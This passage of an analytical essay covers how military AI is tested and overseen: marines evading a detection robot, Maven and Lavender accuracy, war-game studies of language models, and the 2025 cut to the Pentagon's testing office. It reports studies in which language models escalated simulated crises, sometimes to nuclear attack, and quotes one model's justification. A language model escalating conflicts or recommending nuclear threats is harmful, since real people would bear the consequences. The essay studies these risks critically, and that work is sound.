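The other well-known failure came from Squad X, a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to help infantry squads sense their surroundings. DARPA's Phil Root described the failure to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, who published the account in his book *Four Battlegrounds* in February 2023. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* gives the details.

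For six days, marines walked around in front of a robot to train its software to detect people. On the seventh, they tried to touch the robot without being detected. The robot stood in the centre of a traffic circle, according to Business Insider. Eight marines tried, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and another approached behind a stripped fir tree. The software had learned what people look like when walking, so it missed marines who looked different.

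The story of the box and the somersaults rests on fairly thin evidence. It is Root's recollection, retold by Scharre, and the published accounts include neither a date for the test nor a technical report. They also leave out how often the robot detected people who simply walked up to it that day. If it also missed many of them, the software was just poor, and the box and the somersaults mattered less than they seem to.

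The numbers are small as well. Suppose the robot had some fixed chance, *p*, of detecting each attempt. The probability that it would miss all of *n* independent attempts is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With eight attempts, that probability stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 31%. Since four of the marines moved in pairs, there were at most six separate attempts, which raises the limit to about 39%. The result is therefore compatible with a sensor that catches more than a third of such tricks, although that would still be too few for guard duty.

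The marines had spent six days watching what the developers taught the robot, an advantage an enemy might lack, but an enemy can keep trying until something works. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not reflect what AI could do by 2023, but he expected people to go on finding cases the training had missed.

Like the Air Force story, this one has been exaggerated in retelling. Plummer's 2025 version has the marines advancing on an autonomous weapon, whereas Squad X was developing a way to detect people. The episode best supports a method of testing. In one day, a few marines with permission to cheat found a weakness that six days of ordinary walking had not exposed. That kind of test is cheap, and a service could run it on any recogniser before buying the system.

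### Cummings's case for certification

Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineering professor and one of the US Navy's first female fighter pilots, had argued before either story became public that such software was not ready. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she separated weapons by how much uncertainty they have to handle. There is little for a Tomahawk missile flying to a building on a map, and its scene-matching software, which does not use machine learning, performs better than a pilot at this task. There is far more uncertainty when a weapon has to find moving targets. Image recognisers of the time could identify a school bus on its wheels but not on its side, and vehicles on a battlefield are often in odd positions.

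Cummings wanted strict certification rather than a ban or the usual alternative, a requirement for "meaningful human control". Cummings distrusted that requirement because people under time pressure also make terrible mistakes. In 1994 two American F-15s shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, and one investigation counted 130 human errors behind the incident. Under Cummings's proposal, a person would certify the target, and rigorous tests would have to show that the weapon identified such targets better than people do in similar circumstances. If a weapon ever passed, Cummings thought armed forces would be obliged to use it. Manufacturers would also lose their legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

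*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) made the fuller technical argument. A driver who sees snow over a lane marking fills in the missing line from experience. Cummings argued that machine learning works only from the bottom up, by matching patterns in sensor data, so it does worst when information is missing and the stakes are highest. Developers can add examples of each new problem, but Cummings doubted that they could ever add enough.

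Cummings then discussed the nine-level scale of technological maturity, on which a prototype works in a "relevant" environment at level 6 and in a realistic one at level 7. Cummings placed self-driving cars at level 6, because their best demonstrations took place on well-marked roads in good weather. Cummings also cited GAO's finding that, for military technologies that officials had wrongly placed at level 7, 60% of the growth in programme costs came after production began. Cummings proposed clear criteria and tests to establish that a system had reached level 7, with substantial human oversight in any safety-critical use. Browne and Bailey's later warning about level 7 suggests that even that level may be too low a standard.

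The weak point was the evidence, which came mostly from cars and medicine. The car evidence has since become more mixed. In its own analyses, the robotaxi company Waymo has found that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) rejects any claim that AI drives better than people, because remote staff still assist the cars. Cummings also points out that Waymo had to recall its whole fleet because its cars drove around stopped school buses.

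The more durable part of the argument concerns how developers discover faults. In the 2026 paper, Cummings sorted California's self-driving crashes from 2023 into four groups:

| Apparent cause | Share of crashes | Did designers anticipate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Braking for something that may not have been there | 50% | No |
| Unexpected actions by others | 33% | No |
| Missed obstacles | 10% | Yes |
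| Bad plans | 7% | Yes |

On these figures, 83% of the crashes were of kinds that emerged only on real roads. The first row is probably too high, since it consists of cars that another driver hit from behind, and that happens in about 30% of human crashes anyway. Even so, the pattern is a good reason to test weapons on physical ranges as well as in simulation, which is what Cummings recommends. (The paper's case against generative AI in weapons rests partly on results from GPT-4, which newer models have left far behind.)

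### The commission's case for speed

Congress had meanwhile set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), whose members saw the same problem differently. Schmidt chaired this commission too, and its vice chair was Robert Work, who had started Maven. Its interim report called adopting AI for defence "an urgent national imperative" (cited in Breaking Defense, 2019).

In the opening letter of the NSCAI's final report, published in March 2021, the chairs wrote that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to be "AI-ready" by 2025. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* urged the government to start fielding AI systems immediately, because China, a committed competitor, was organising to win and the United States was not. By this reasoning, delay would endanger lives and security, a risk missing from warnings about faulty software.

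NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* acknowledges that AI is often brittle at the limits of its competence, and that those limits are hard to know in advance. The commissioners considered existing testing methods inadequate and called for "an entirely new type". They wanted testing to continue after fielding, with aggressive stress tests, new test ranges, and software that monitors each component and handles errors. They also recommended that NIST supply standards and measurements, and that every military service have a full-time senior official for Responsible AI.

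Cummings and the commission agreed about the weakness and largely about the tests, but they disagreed about what to do until good tests existed. Cummings would have kept machine-learning weapons off the battlefield until they passed such tests. The commission wanted leaders to decide, case by case, how much confidence was enough, and to accept some risk. That is a reasonable way to run a war, but it requires someone to know the risk, and the commission itself said the means of measuring it were missing.

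The commission opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons because it expected Russia and China to break any promise they made. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* notes that the commission still worried that unchecked use of these weapons could accidentally start or escalate a conflict. A reply in Just Security objected that the commission had traced that danger to system failures and unpredictable interactions but said too little about how the same unpredictability would affect civilians.

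### What had changed by the end of 2022

The warnings had changed what officials wrote and how they organised themselves. The Pentagon had principles, a plan and a growing number of staff with Responsible AI in their job descriptions. But even the organisation was unsettled. Hicks had put the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in charge of the work in 2021, and in 2022 the Pentagon dissolved the center and passed its duties to the new AI office.

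Testing had changed less. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023), which examined how the Air Force tests AI, still quoted the commission's two-year-old call for a new type of testing. The certification scheme Cummings had asked for did not exist, and Cummings was still asking for one in 2026.

There is no public sign that either failed test led the Pentagon to cancel a system or to require a new check before fielding others. The marines' test could not have influenced the public or Congress in these years, because hardly anyone outside the program knew of it until early 2023. The Air Force test was public, but the program was experimental, nobody had been hurt, and the general who disclosed the failure presented it as a data problem. The test itself was not a scandal, since experiments are meant to find such faults before deployment.

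The purpose of Responsible AI may also have weakened the warnings. According to GAO's summary, the 2022 plan was to build trust to overcome hesitancy and speed up adoption. Hesitancy is a fault when the software works, but it is the correct response to a recogniser that is 90% confident and 25% accurate. A programme that measured its success by adoption had little reason to encourage hesitancy.

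## Targeting software and language models enter use, 2023–early 2025

While the Pentagon was writing its principles, Maven was changing from a tool for watching drone video into one for choosing targets. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson that traces this change. Special operators in Somalia found the first version so useless in 2017 that they disconnected it. They later returned to it with a contractor's help, and in one raid it detected a person in the bushes whom every human screener had missed, though more than half of its detections were wrong.

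In 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that shows detections, sensor feeds and friendly forces on one map. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used it to send Ukrainian forces "points of interest", meaning potential targets. The corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. The software then spread throughout the US military.

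### Maven against human analysts

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from the same corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarizes a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for the corps's human analysts. Maven was trained largely on data from deserts and did worse elsewhere.

*Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The software also had trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Maven's engineers had met the same distribution shift in their first week in the field.

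US forces continued to use Maven. In February 2024, it helped them narrow down targets for more than 85 airstrikes in Iraq and Syria, and find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea.

Maven's attraction was its speed. One targeting officer told Bloomberg that the system made it possible to decide on 80 targets an hour instead of 30. As a rough illustration, if the two accuracy figures applied to those targets and nobody corrected any errors, an hour's work would yield about 25 correct targets and five wrong ones without Maven, and 48 correct and 32 wrong with it. That is nearly twice as many correct targets and more than six times as many mistakes.

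Analysts review Maven's detections, so they should remove many of the mistakes. But the published percentages measure Maven and people separately, while troops use the two together. It is also unclear whether 60% was the share of objects that Maven found or the share of its detections that were right.

The corps improved the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the subject of CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes an assessment that about 20 people using the software matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS adds that performance has improved dramatically since then and that the software can speed up decisions without reducing rigour, but it gives no accuracy figures for either claim.

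The 60% figure is therefore historical, and nobody outside the programme knows the current one. Newer tests of other recognisers, such as the Dutch one on videos from Ukraine, suggest that performance still depends heavily on the setting, but they can't show how well Maven performed when the United States used it against Iran in 2026.

### Lavender

In early April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call reported that Israel's military was using software called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as targets. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, had spoken to six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war, according to Common Dreams.

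Human Rights Watch (2024) described how Lavender appears to work. Developers start with people the military already suspects of belonging to an armed group. An algorithm looks for patterns in surveillance data on those people, then scores other residents on how closely they fit those patterns. Officers choose the score above which a person can become a target. Much of this account comes from a February 2023 talk by an officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, about a tool first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes it was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

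A 2021 book by the unit's commander describes a similar "target machine" and suggests that signs such as sharing a chat group with a suspected militant, or repeatedly changing phones or addresses, might raise a person's score. If Lavender counted changes of phone or address, the war could have made it less accurate, because displaced civilians change addresses and often phones. Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza in October 2023. Outsiders do not know whether Lavender became less accurate for this reason, or whether its developers retrained it to allow for displacement.

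According to Ynetnews, the military approved extensive use of Lavender after an intelligence unit checked a random sample and concluded that the system was 90% accurate. Longreads (2024) quotes the +972 article on the first stages of the war, when officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. One source typically spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the person was male. Some of the people marked in error had only a loose connection to militants.

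UPI (2024) reported that the Guardian put the number of people the system had identified at 37,000. If a tenth of them were identified by mistake, that would be about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review the entire list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Checking each person's sex would catch women marked by mistake but not men.

Even if the sample was sound, the 90% figure applies to only one threshold. An officer who lowers the threshold to get more targets will usually get a higher share of errors too. The figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Human Rights Watch worries that the military defines membership very broadly, in which case some of the "correct" 90% might not have been lawful targets.

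In a statement to the Guardian, Israel's military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and not a list of people eligible for attack. It said analysts must independently verify each target, and commanders must assess likely civilian harm before every strike.

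The denial is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 talk, which described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", unless the denial concerned a different tool or the military had stopped using that one. But the 10% error rate and the 20 seconds come from anonymous accounts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the systems, although the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy. Human Rights Watch also could not document when or where the military used the tools.

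If the officers' account is right, the military tested Lavender before using it, knew its error rate, and decided that rate was acceptable.

### Why the weapons directive did not apply

The United States had no rule requiring a senior review of software like this, because Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems. The directive's testing rules would apply to Maven's recogniser if a company built it into a missile launcher, but they do not apply when the recogniser runs on an analyst's computer and the analyst passes the target to a missile crew.

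There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. Almost anything can support a decision. In Afghanistan in 2001, Drew Cukor, the marine officer who later ran Maven, kept the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables, and it would make little sense to require two under secretaries to approve a spreadsheet. A person also remains legally responsible for the strike.

Unlike a spreadsheet, which contains names that someone typed into it, Maven proposes targets that nobody has seen before. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case in which an analyst receives a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. The chosen target is about to move, so the analyst asks for new options, and the software suggests a weapon with a larger blast and revises the estimate. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh the danger to civilians and make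 the decision, but the software has supplied the target, the weapon and the estimate of harm.

Some users no longer saw much distinction between Maven and a weapons system. One officer told Manson about quickly agreeing with the algorithm again and again: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, agreed that Maven was a weapons system. In the Pentagon's own demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, a user selects a detected target, compares the available aircraft or missiles, and orders the strike from one interface.

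Maven was still subject to the 2020 ethical principles, the laws of war and each command's own targeting procedures, but none of these required an outside review of the software before troops used it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose a mandatory legal review of such software as a "means or method of warfare", and standards that it must meet before the Pentagon buys it.

### Language models in war games

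Language models reached this software in late 2024. That November, Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's language model Claude to classified networks, and Claude came to power Maven's language functions. Users could ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and request possible courses of action. An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

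Researchers had already begun testing how such models behave in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a war game among eight invented countries, all run by copies of the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model then described the consequences. In the prompts, the researchers told the models that their actions would have real effects and did not mention a simulation.

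The researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity and scored each one:

score = 2ˣ − 4, where *x* runs from 1 (de-escalation) to 6 (nuclear attack)

Peace talks therefore score −2, a military show of force 4, and a nuclear attack 60. They ran each model ten times from each of three starting points. In the neutral one, no country had attacked another:

| Model | Violent non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
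|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0.00% | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4 base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.1 |

GPT-4 base is GPT-4 before its developers trained it to follow instructions and avoid harm. In one run it produced "We have it! Let's use it" as the justification for a nuclear attack. No one would deploy that version, so its results mainly show how much the later training matters.

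All the models escalated at the outset, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. In some runs, escalation scores rose by more than half in a single day. The evidence for steady escalation is weaker. Average scores were higher at the end than at the start, but most of those differences could have been due to chance.

The score can also mislead. GPT-4 took no violent actions but scored twice as high as Llama 2 Chat, because it took about three times as many actions overall, including many shows of force. Someone choosing the model with the lower average score would have picked Llama 2 Chat, which occasionally launched nuclear weapons.

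The experiment had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have been more careful. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) made that comparison in a two-move game about a conflict between the United States and China. Models and people agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model. How aggressive the models were also depended on whether they had to act out a discussion among the players or simply state the team's decision. They also failed to reflect the players' backgrounds and preferences.

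### The reply from the critics

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, objected that these studies tested models as no careful staff officer would use them. They rebuilt the neutral version of Rivera's game with a small, lightly safeguarded model, Mistral 7B, and tried a few simple changes. One was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The others added up to 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800:

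| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature near zero | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the last change, nuclear actions disappeared altogether. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature, since the government was going to use them anyway and could do a lot to control them with little effort. In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, Panter adds that too much scepticism could hand an advantage to less scrupulous rivals.

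The criticism is fair, since a war game with default settings reveals little about a system that has tailored instructions, good data and trained users. But the counter-study also has gaps. It covered only one model, and its score rewarded restraint without measuring whether a country achieved anything, so a model that always gave in would have scored very well. It recorded no nuclear actions in ten runs, but by the same calculation used for the marines and the robot, the true chance could be as high as 26% per run.

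If one sentence can more than halve the escalation score, a different sentence from a tired or belligerent officer might raise it. So a commander who relies on careful wording for safety needs to know that everyone will use it.

All the models in these early studies are now obsolete, and tests of newer ones have not settled the matter. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in nuclear crises. Their reasoning was far more sophisticated than that of the earlier models, yet the taboo against nuclear weapons did not restrain them. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but happened. Under pressure the models sometimes reduced the violence, but none made a concession or withdrew.

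Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, ran the largest test, collecting about 380,000 answers from eight models across 151 scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, and nearly all of those answers recommended threats rather than use. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three of the eight models. When the researchers asked the same question five times with the options shuffled, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts.

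Some of that inconsistency came from the temperature, which the researchers set at 1. A lower setting would probably make a model repeat its answers more often, though those answers may still be bad. Jensen and colleagues also caution that their multiple-choice format does not reflect how anyone should use a model. Panter's objection still holds, because none of these studies tested a model as a headquarters would set it up.

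### Lower safety thresholds

Panter also wants the Pentagon to vet companies' claims independently and introduce AI in stages, but this doesn't settle how well a model must perform to pass. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that nobody has properly set that standard for general-purpose models, and that the Pentagon is therefore accepting them on weaker evidence than it traditionally demands of defence systems. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

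Their argument starts with nuclear power. During the Cold War, the engineer Chauncey Starr argued that society must first decide how much risk it will accept, and that engineers should then measure whether a machine stays within that limit. For nuclear plants, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers in other fields also start with a limit, then define one use in one environment and gather evidence that the system is safe enough for it. One common scale of limits ranges from at least 90% reliability at the lowest level to more than 99.99% at the highest.

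Khlaaf and Myers West contend that AI companies test a model on general tasks, probe it for harmful answers, and call the result safety, without setting a numerical limit or specifying a military use. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, because no test could certify vehicles in general. A general-purpose model can also fail in more ways than one built for a single job.

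Their main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate such models for defence. The task force evaluated general capabilities instead of starting from established safety methods, and it ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The Navy's chief information officer had advised against using commercial models in operations because of their security weaknesses.

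Khlaaf and Myers West make a stronger case on method than on measurement, since they do not compare the failure rate of a fielded language model with that of another fielded weapon or program. Their reliability scale is also a poor fit for target recognition, because engineers designed it for protective equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. The traditional process was also less strict in practice than on paper, as the M16 and the Patriot showed.

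The best answer to those who would hold military software to the standard of a reactor is that human analysts were never 99.99% reliable. If software replaces or assists them, demanding that standard could keep a worse method in use and lead to more deaths. In August 2021, a US drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. One member of the Maven team later claimed that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project, though this is speculation.

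Khlaaf and Myers West reject comparisons between AI and people because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That difference matters, since copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once, whereas tired analysts will make different ones. But the comparison is still worth making if it considers the kinds of error as well as how often AI and people are wrong.

The answer also depends on evidence that its supporters have not published. In the one public comparison for Maven, human analysts did better than Maven. A fair test would compare analysts who use the software with analysts who don't, under the same time pressure and on the same images of jungle, snow and desert.

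## The cut to independent weapons testing, 2025–2026

In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the civilian posts in the Pentagon's testing office by about three-quarters. At the time, the office's testers were still working out how to judge weapons whose software could change every week. Comparing analysts who use Maven with analysts who don't would also take many trials, run by people with no stake in the result.

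### Why AI takes so many trials

A system that never fails in *n* trials under realistic conditions may still have a true failure rate, *p*, above zero. For instance, a system that fails one time in 500 will get through 100 trials without a failure about 82% of the time.

If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers commonly rule out any failure rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one for which:

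(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

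At ten trials a day, 3,000 trials take 300 days. One error in 1,000 is a modest standard for software that examines ten images a second, because the software would still make a mistake about every 100 seconds.

The same arithmetic applies to a missile, but engineers understand the physics of a rocket motor well enough to predict much of its behaviour from a few firings. They have no comparable theory for a neural network, so they depend more on trials.

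Strictly speaking, every update sets the count of clean trials back to zero, because the earlier trials tested the old version. Schmidt and Guertin, the last two directors of the testing office before the cut, note in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (2026) that the Navy updated the combat software of warships at sea in 2024. Developers can rerun old tests to see whether an update has broken anything, but those tests cover only the conditions somebody thought of earlier. Engineers can sometimes show that a change to hand-written software affected only one part, but retraining a neural network can change every number in it.

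The trials also have to represent the conditions of use. Suppose a recogniser passes 3,000 trials in the desert, and troops then use it in forest a tenth of the time. Testers can't tell from the desert trials how often it will fail in forest. In the worst case it always fails there, which makes its overall failure rate about one in ten instead of one in 1,000. Testers who want the same assurance for desert, forest, snow and city need about 3,000 failure-free trials in each.

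Pentagon testers knew about these problems. The department's web page on *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* calls comprehensive testing "challenging for many AI components". In February 2025 the department published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, which covers tests during development. The testing office had also drafted a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, according to the *Executive Summary* of its fiscal 2024 report.

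### Hegseth's order

Hegseth set out the cut in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo dated 27 May. The office could keep 30 civilians, at most one of them a senior executive, and 15 military staff. The other civilians would get dismissal notices within seven days or return to the military services that employed them. Hegseth put the office's senior executives on leave and ended all contractor support within the same week. Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for testing, became acting director. After 60 days, the office could ask for contractors if it still needed them, subject to the deputy secretary's review.

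Hegseth's main reason was that an internal review had identified "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", meaning work that others already did or that the law did not require. He wrote that this work made it harder for the department to get the best systems to troops quickly, and that removing it would make the armed forces more lethal, ready and efficient. The changes would also save more than $300 million a year. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman said the order would return the office to its intended role as an oversight body and place more trust in the services and combatant commands.

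The Pentagon put more weight on speed as the year went on. In November, Hegseth announced a wider overhaul of how it buys weapons, and told an audience at the National War College, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This makes some sense, because troops can die waiting for a weapon as well as from using a faulty one. But no one can judge whether the trade is worthwhile without knowing how faulty the early weapon is.

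Some experienced officials partly agreed with Hegseth. In *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025), former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall called the office valuable but burdensome, and said that its scope had grown over the years and that scaling it back might make sense. In *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (Defense One, 2025), former officials expected the cut to make second opinions worse but not necessarily to reduce safety. The services’ own test agencies still run the trials.

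Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, conceded that the office did work beyond its statutory duties, such as introducing the military services to new testing methods, which they lacked the staff to do themselves. A reviewer looking for non-statutory functions could easily cut this work, although it is what AI testing most needs.

The Pentagon has not published the review behind the order. An unnamed former official told DefenseScoop that the memo did not explain who did the study, why 30 was the right number, or where the $300 million savings figure came from. The office cost about $377 million a year, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*. The saving would be about four-fifths of that budget, and about 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion the Pentagon later proposed to spend in 2027.

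### How many people the office lost

GAO reviewed the reorganisation for Congress and published *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) on 30 June 2026. Its staffing figures look very different from those in the press, mostly because people were counting different things:

| Staff before the order | Source | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | GAO | Civilian posts the office had authority to fill |
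| 118 | CBS News | Civilian employees |
| 106 | Breaking Defense, reporting on GAO's review | Authorised civilian posts with someone in them |
| 94 | A defence official, to DefenseScoop | 82 civilians and 12 military staff |

The same order cut authorised civilian posts by 76%, from 126 to 30, and total staff, including soldiers, by 52%, from 94 to 45. The second figure is why headlines in May 2025 reported that the office was losing half its staff. The gap between 106 and 82 civilians is harder to explain. The official may have left out civilians on the services' payrolls, or people who had already gone.

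None of these counts includes contractors. Air & Space Forces Magazine put their number at between 100 and 200, and Zacharias estimated that the cuts affected perhaps 250 testers in total. That total may be the most useful number for judging the office's technical capacity, though it is also the roughest.

The office later regained some posts and had 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026, according to GAO. The figure of 45 in Hegseth's order is not comparable because it included 15 military staff. The recovery was uneven. The team that tests weapons against cyberattack had ten posts before the order, five just after it and nine by January. The team for land warfare fell from 19 posts to four, then rose to only five.

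### What GAO found

The office's oversight list, which names the programmes whose testing it supervises, shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had held at least 237 throughout the previous four years. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* gives a fall from 251 to 152 because it leaves out programmes overseen only for live-fire testing. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 173 as the number before the removals, but in GAO's data it is the number that remained.

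Some of the 92 weapons programmes removed from the oversight list had finished testing, some had ended, and others had merged, so the shorter list does not by itself show that weapons lost oversight they needed. In other cases the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. GAO did not establish how many of those decisions resulted from the staff shortage, which is what Congress would most need to know.

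Although the list of programmes was shorter, the remaining staff had more work. There were about two programmes for each authorised civilian post before the order, almost six just after it, and nearly four once some posts had returned. The action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had taken on extra weapons, weapons outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise, which is worrying for AI because jamming is among the easiest ways for an enemy to put an autonomous system in unfamiliar conditions.

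The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, kept the Pentagon's raw test data under contract. When the contract stopped, the office's action officers lost access to the central data for about two months, while they were trying to take over programmes from colleagues who had left.

The largest gap in oversight was in rapid fielding. The Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and urgent purchases, skips many of the usual steps. By February 2026 about 110 efforts were using it, and the testing office oversaw 15 of them, according to Military Times (2026). Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that oversight. Action officers feared that the services could use the faster route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The 1983 law does not explicitly cover these programmes, so GAO asked whether Congress should change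 it.

GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity. It also warned that troops might receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls, but that warning relies heavily on interviews with action officers, who had just seen colleagues lose their jobs and had reason to be pessimistic. GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would have caught before the cuts. This is only partly reassuring, because fewer faults will be recorded when fewer people are looking for them.

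After the cut, the office still reported poor results. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, rated only four of 11 systems (36%) as operationally effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. With so few systems, a result that low would occur by chance about one time in five. The office judged 62% of the testing it reviewed to be adequate, much as in earlier years. It is too early to judge the smaller office by this report, because about two-thirds of fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) had passed before Hegseth signed the order.

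Several of the report's criticisms concern the conditions in which brittle software fails. The office often approved test plans only with caveats, noting, for example, that they left out arctic or tropical conditions. It also found that the services had sometimes tested a different version of a system from the one they fielded, or had sent systems to troops early without an operational test.

### Which of these weapons used AI

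The published totals do not separate AI systems from other weapons, so they do not show how many AI systems lost oversight. POGO's main example of a programme that lost oversight is the Army's new XM7 rifle, which is not an AI system. The annual report includes body armour and the Common Tactical Truck, which are not AI systems either. It also covers small drones that aircraft launch in flight and the MQ-25, an uncrewed aircraft that flies from carriers. These rely on a good deal of automation, but automation can run on hand-written rules, as Patriot's did, so they are not necessarily AI in the sense of systems that have learned from data.

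The effect on expertise is easier to trace. The reorganisation abolished the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The directorate's acting head, the office's chief scientist and its software and AI adviser had co-sponsored the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024). Hegseth's order therefore led to the closure of a unit that had sponsored research into how to test AI. The office may have moved some of this work elsewhere, and it finished a report for the Senate on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. But in its annual report the office calls for "deep and broad cutting-edge expertise" in its workforce, which is hard to build while it is dismissing staff.

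### Boats and drones that failed in trials

Meanwhile the Pentagon was buying autonomous vehicles much faster. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, had announced the Replicator programme in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years. Under it, officials awarded contracts for some prototypes within 110 days of settling on a concept, compared with 12 to 18 months under older processes.

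Several autonomous boats failed in Navy trials off California in 2025. In August, Reuters reported that one boat had stalled and another had hit its side and vaulted over its deck. In a separate incident, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. People familiar with the incidents blamed software failures and human error. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November that more than a dozen boats running software from the defence company Anduril had stopped during a Navy exercise in May.

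Schmidt and Guertin mention a drone that could not link to a Navy ship and an AI guidance system that failed under electronic jamming. They write that troops discovered such faults "too late", but the news article they cite is about a trial in Alaska, so at least some of these failures were found before anyone's life depended on the equipment.

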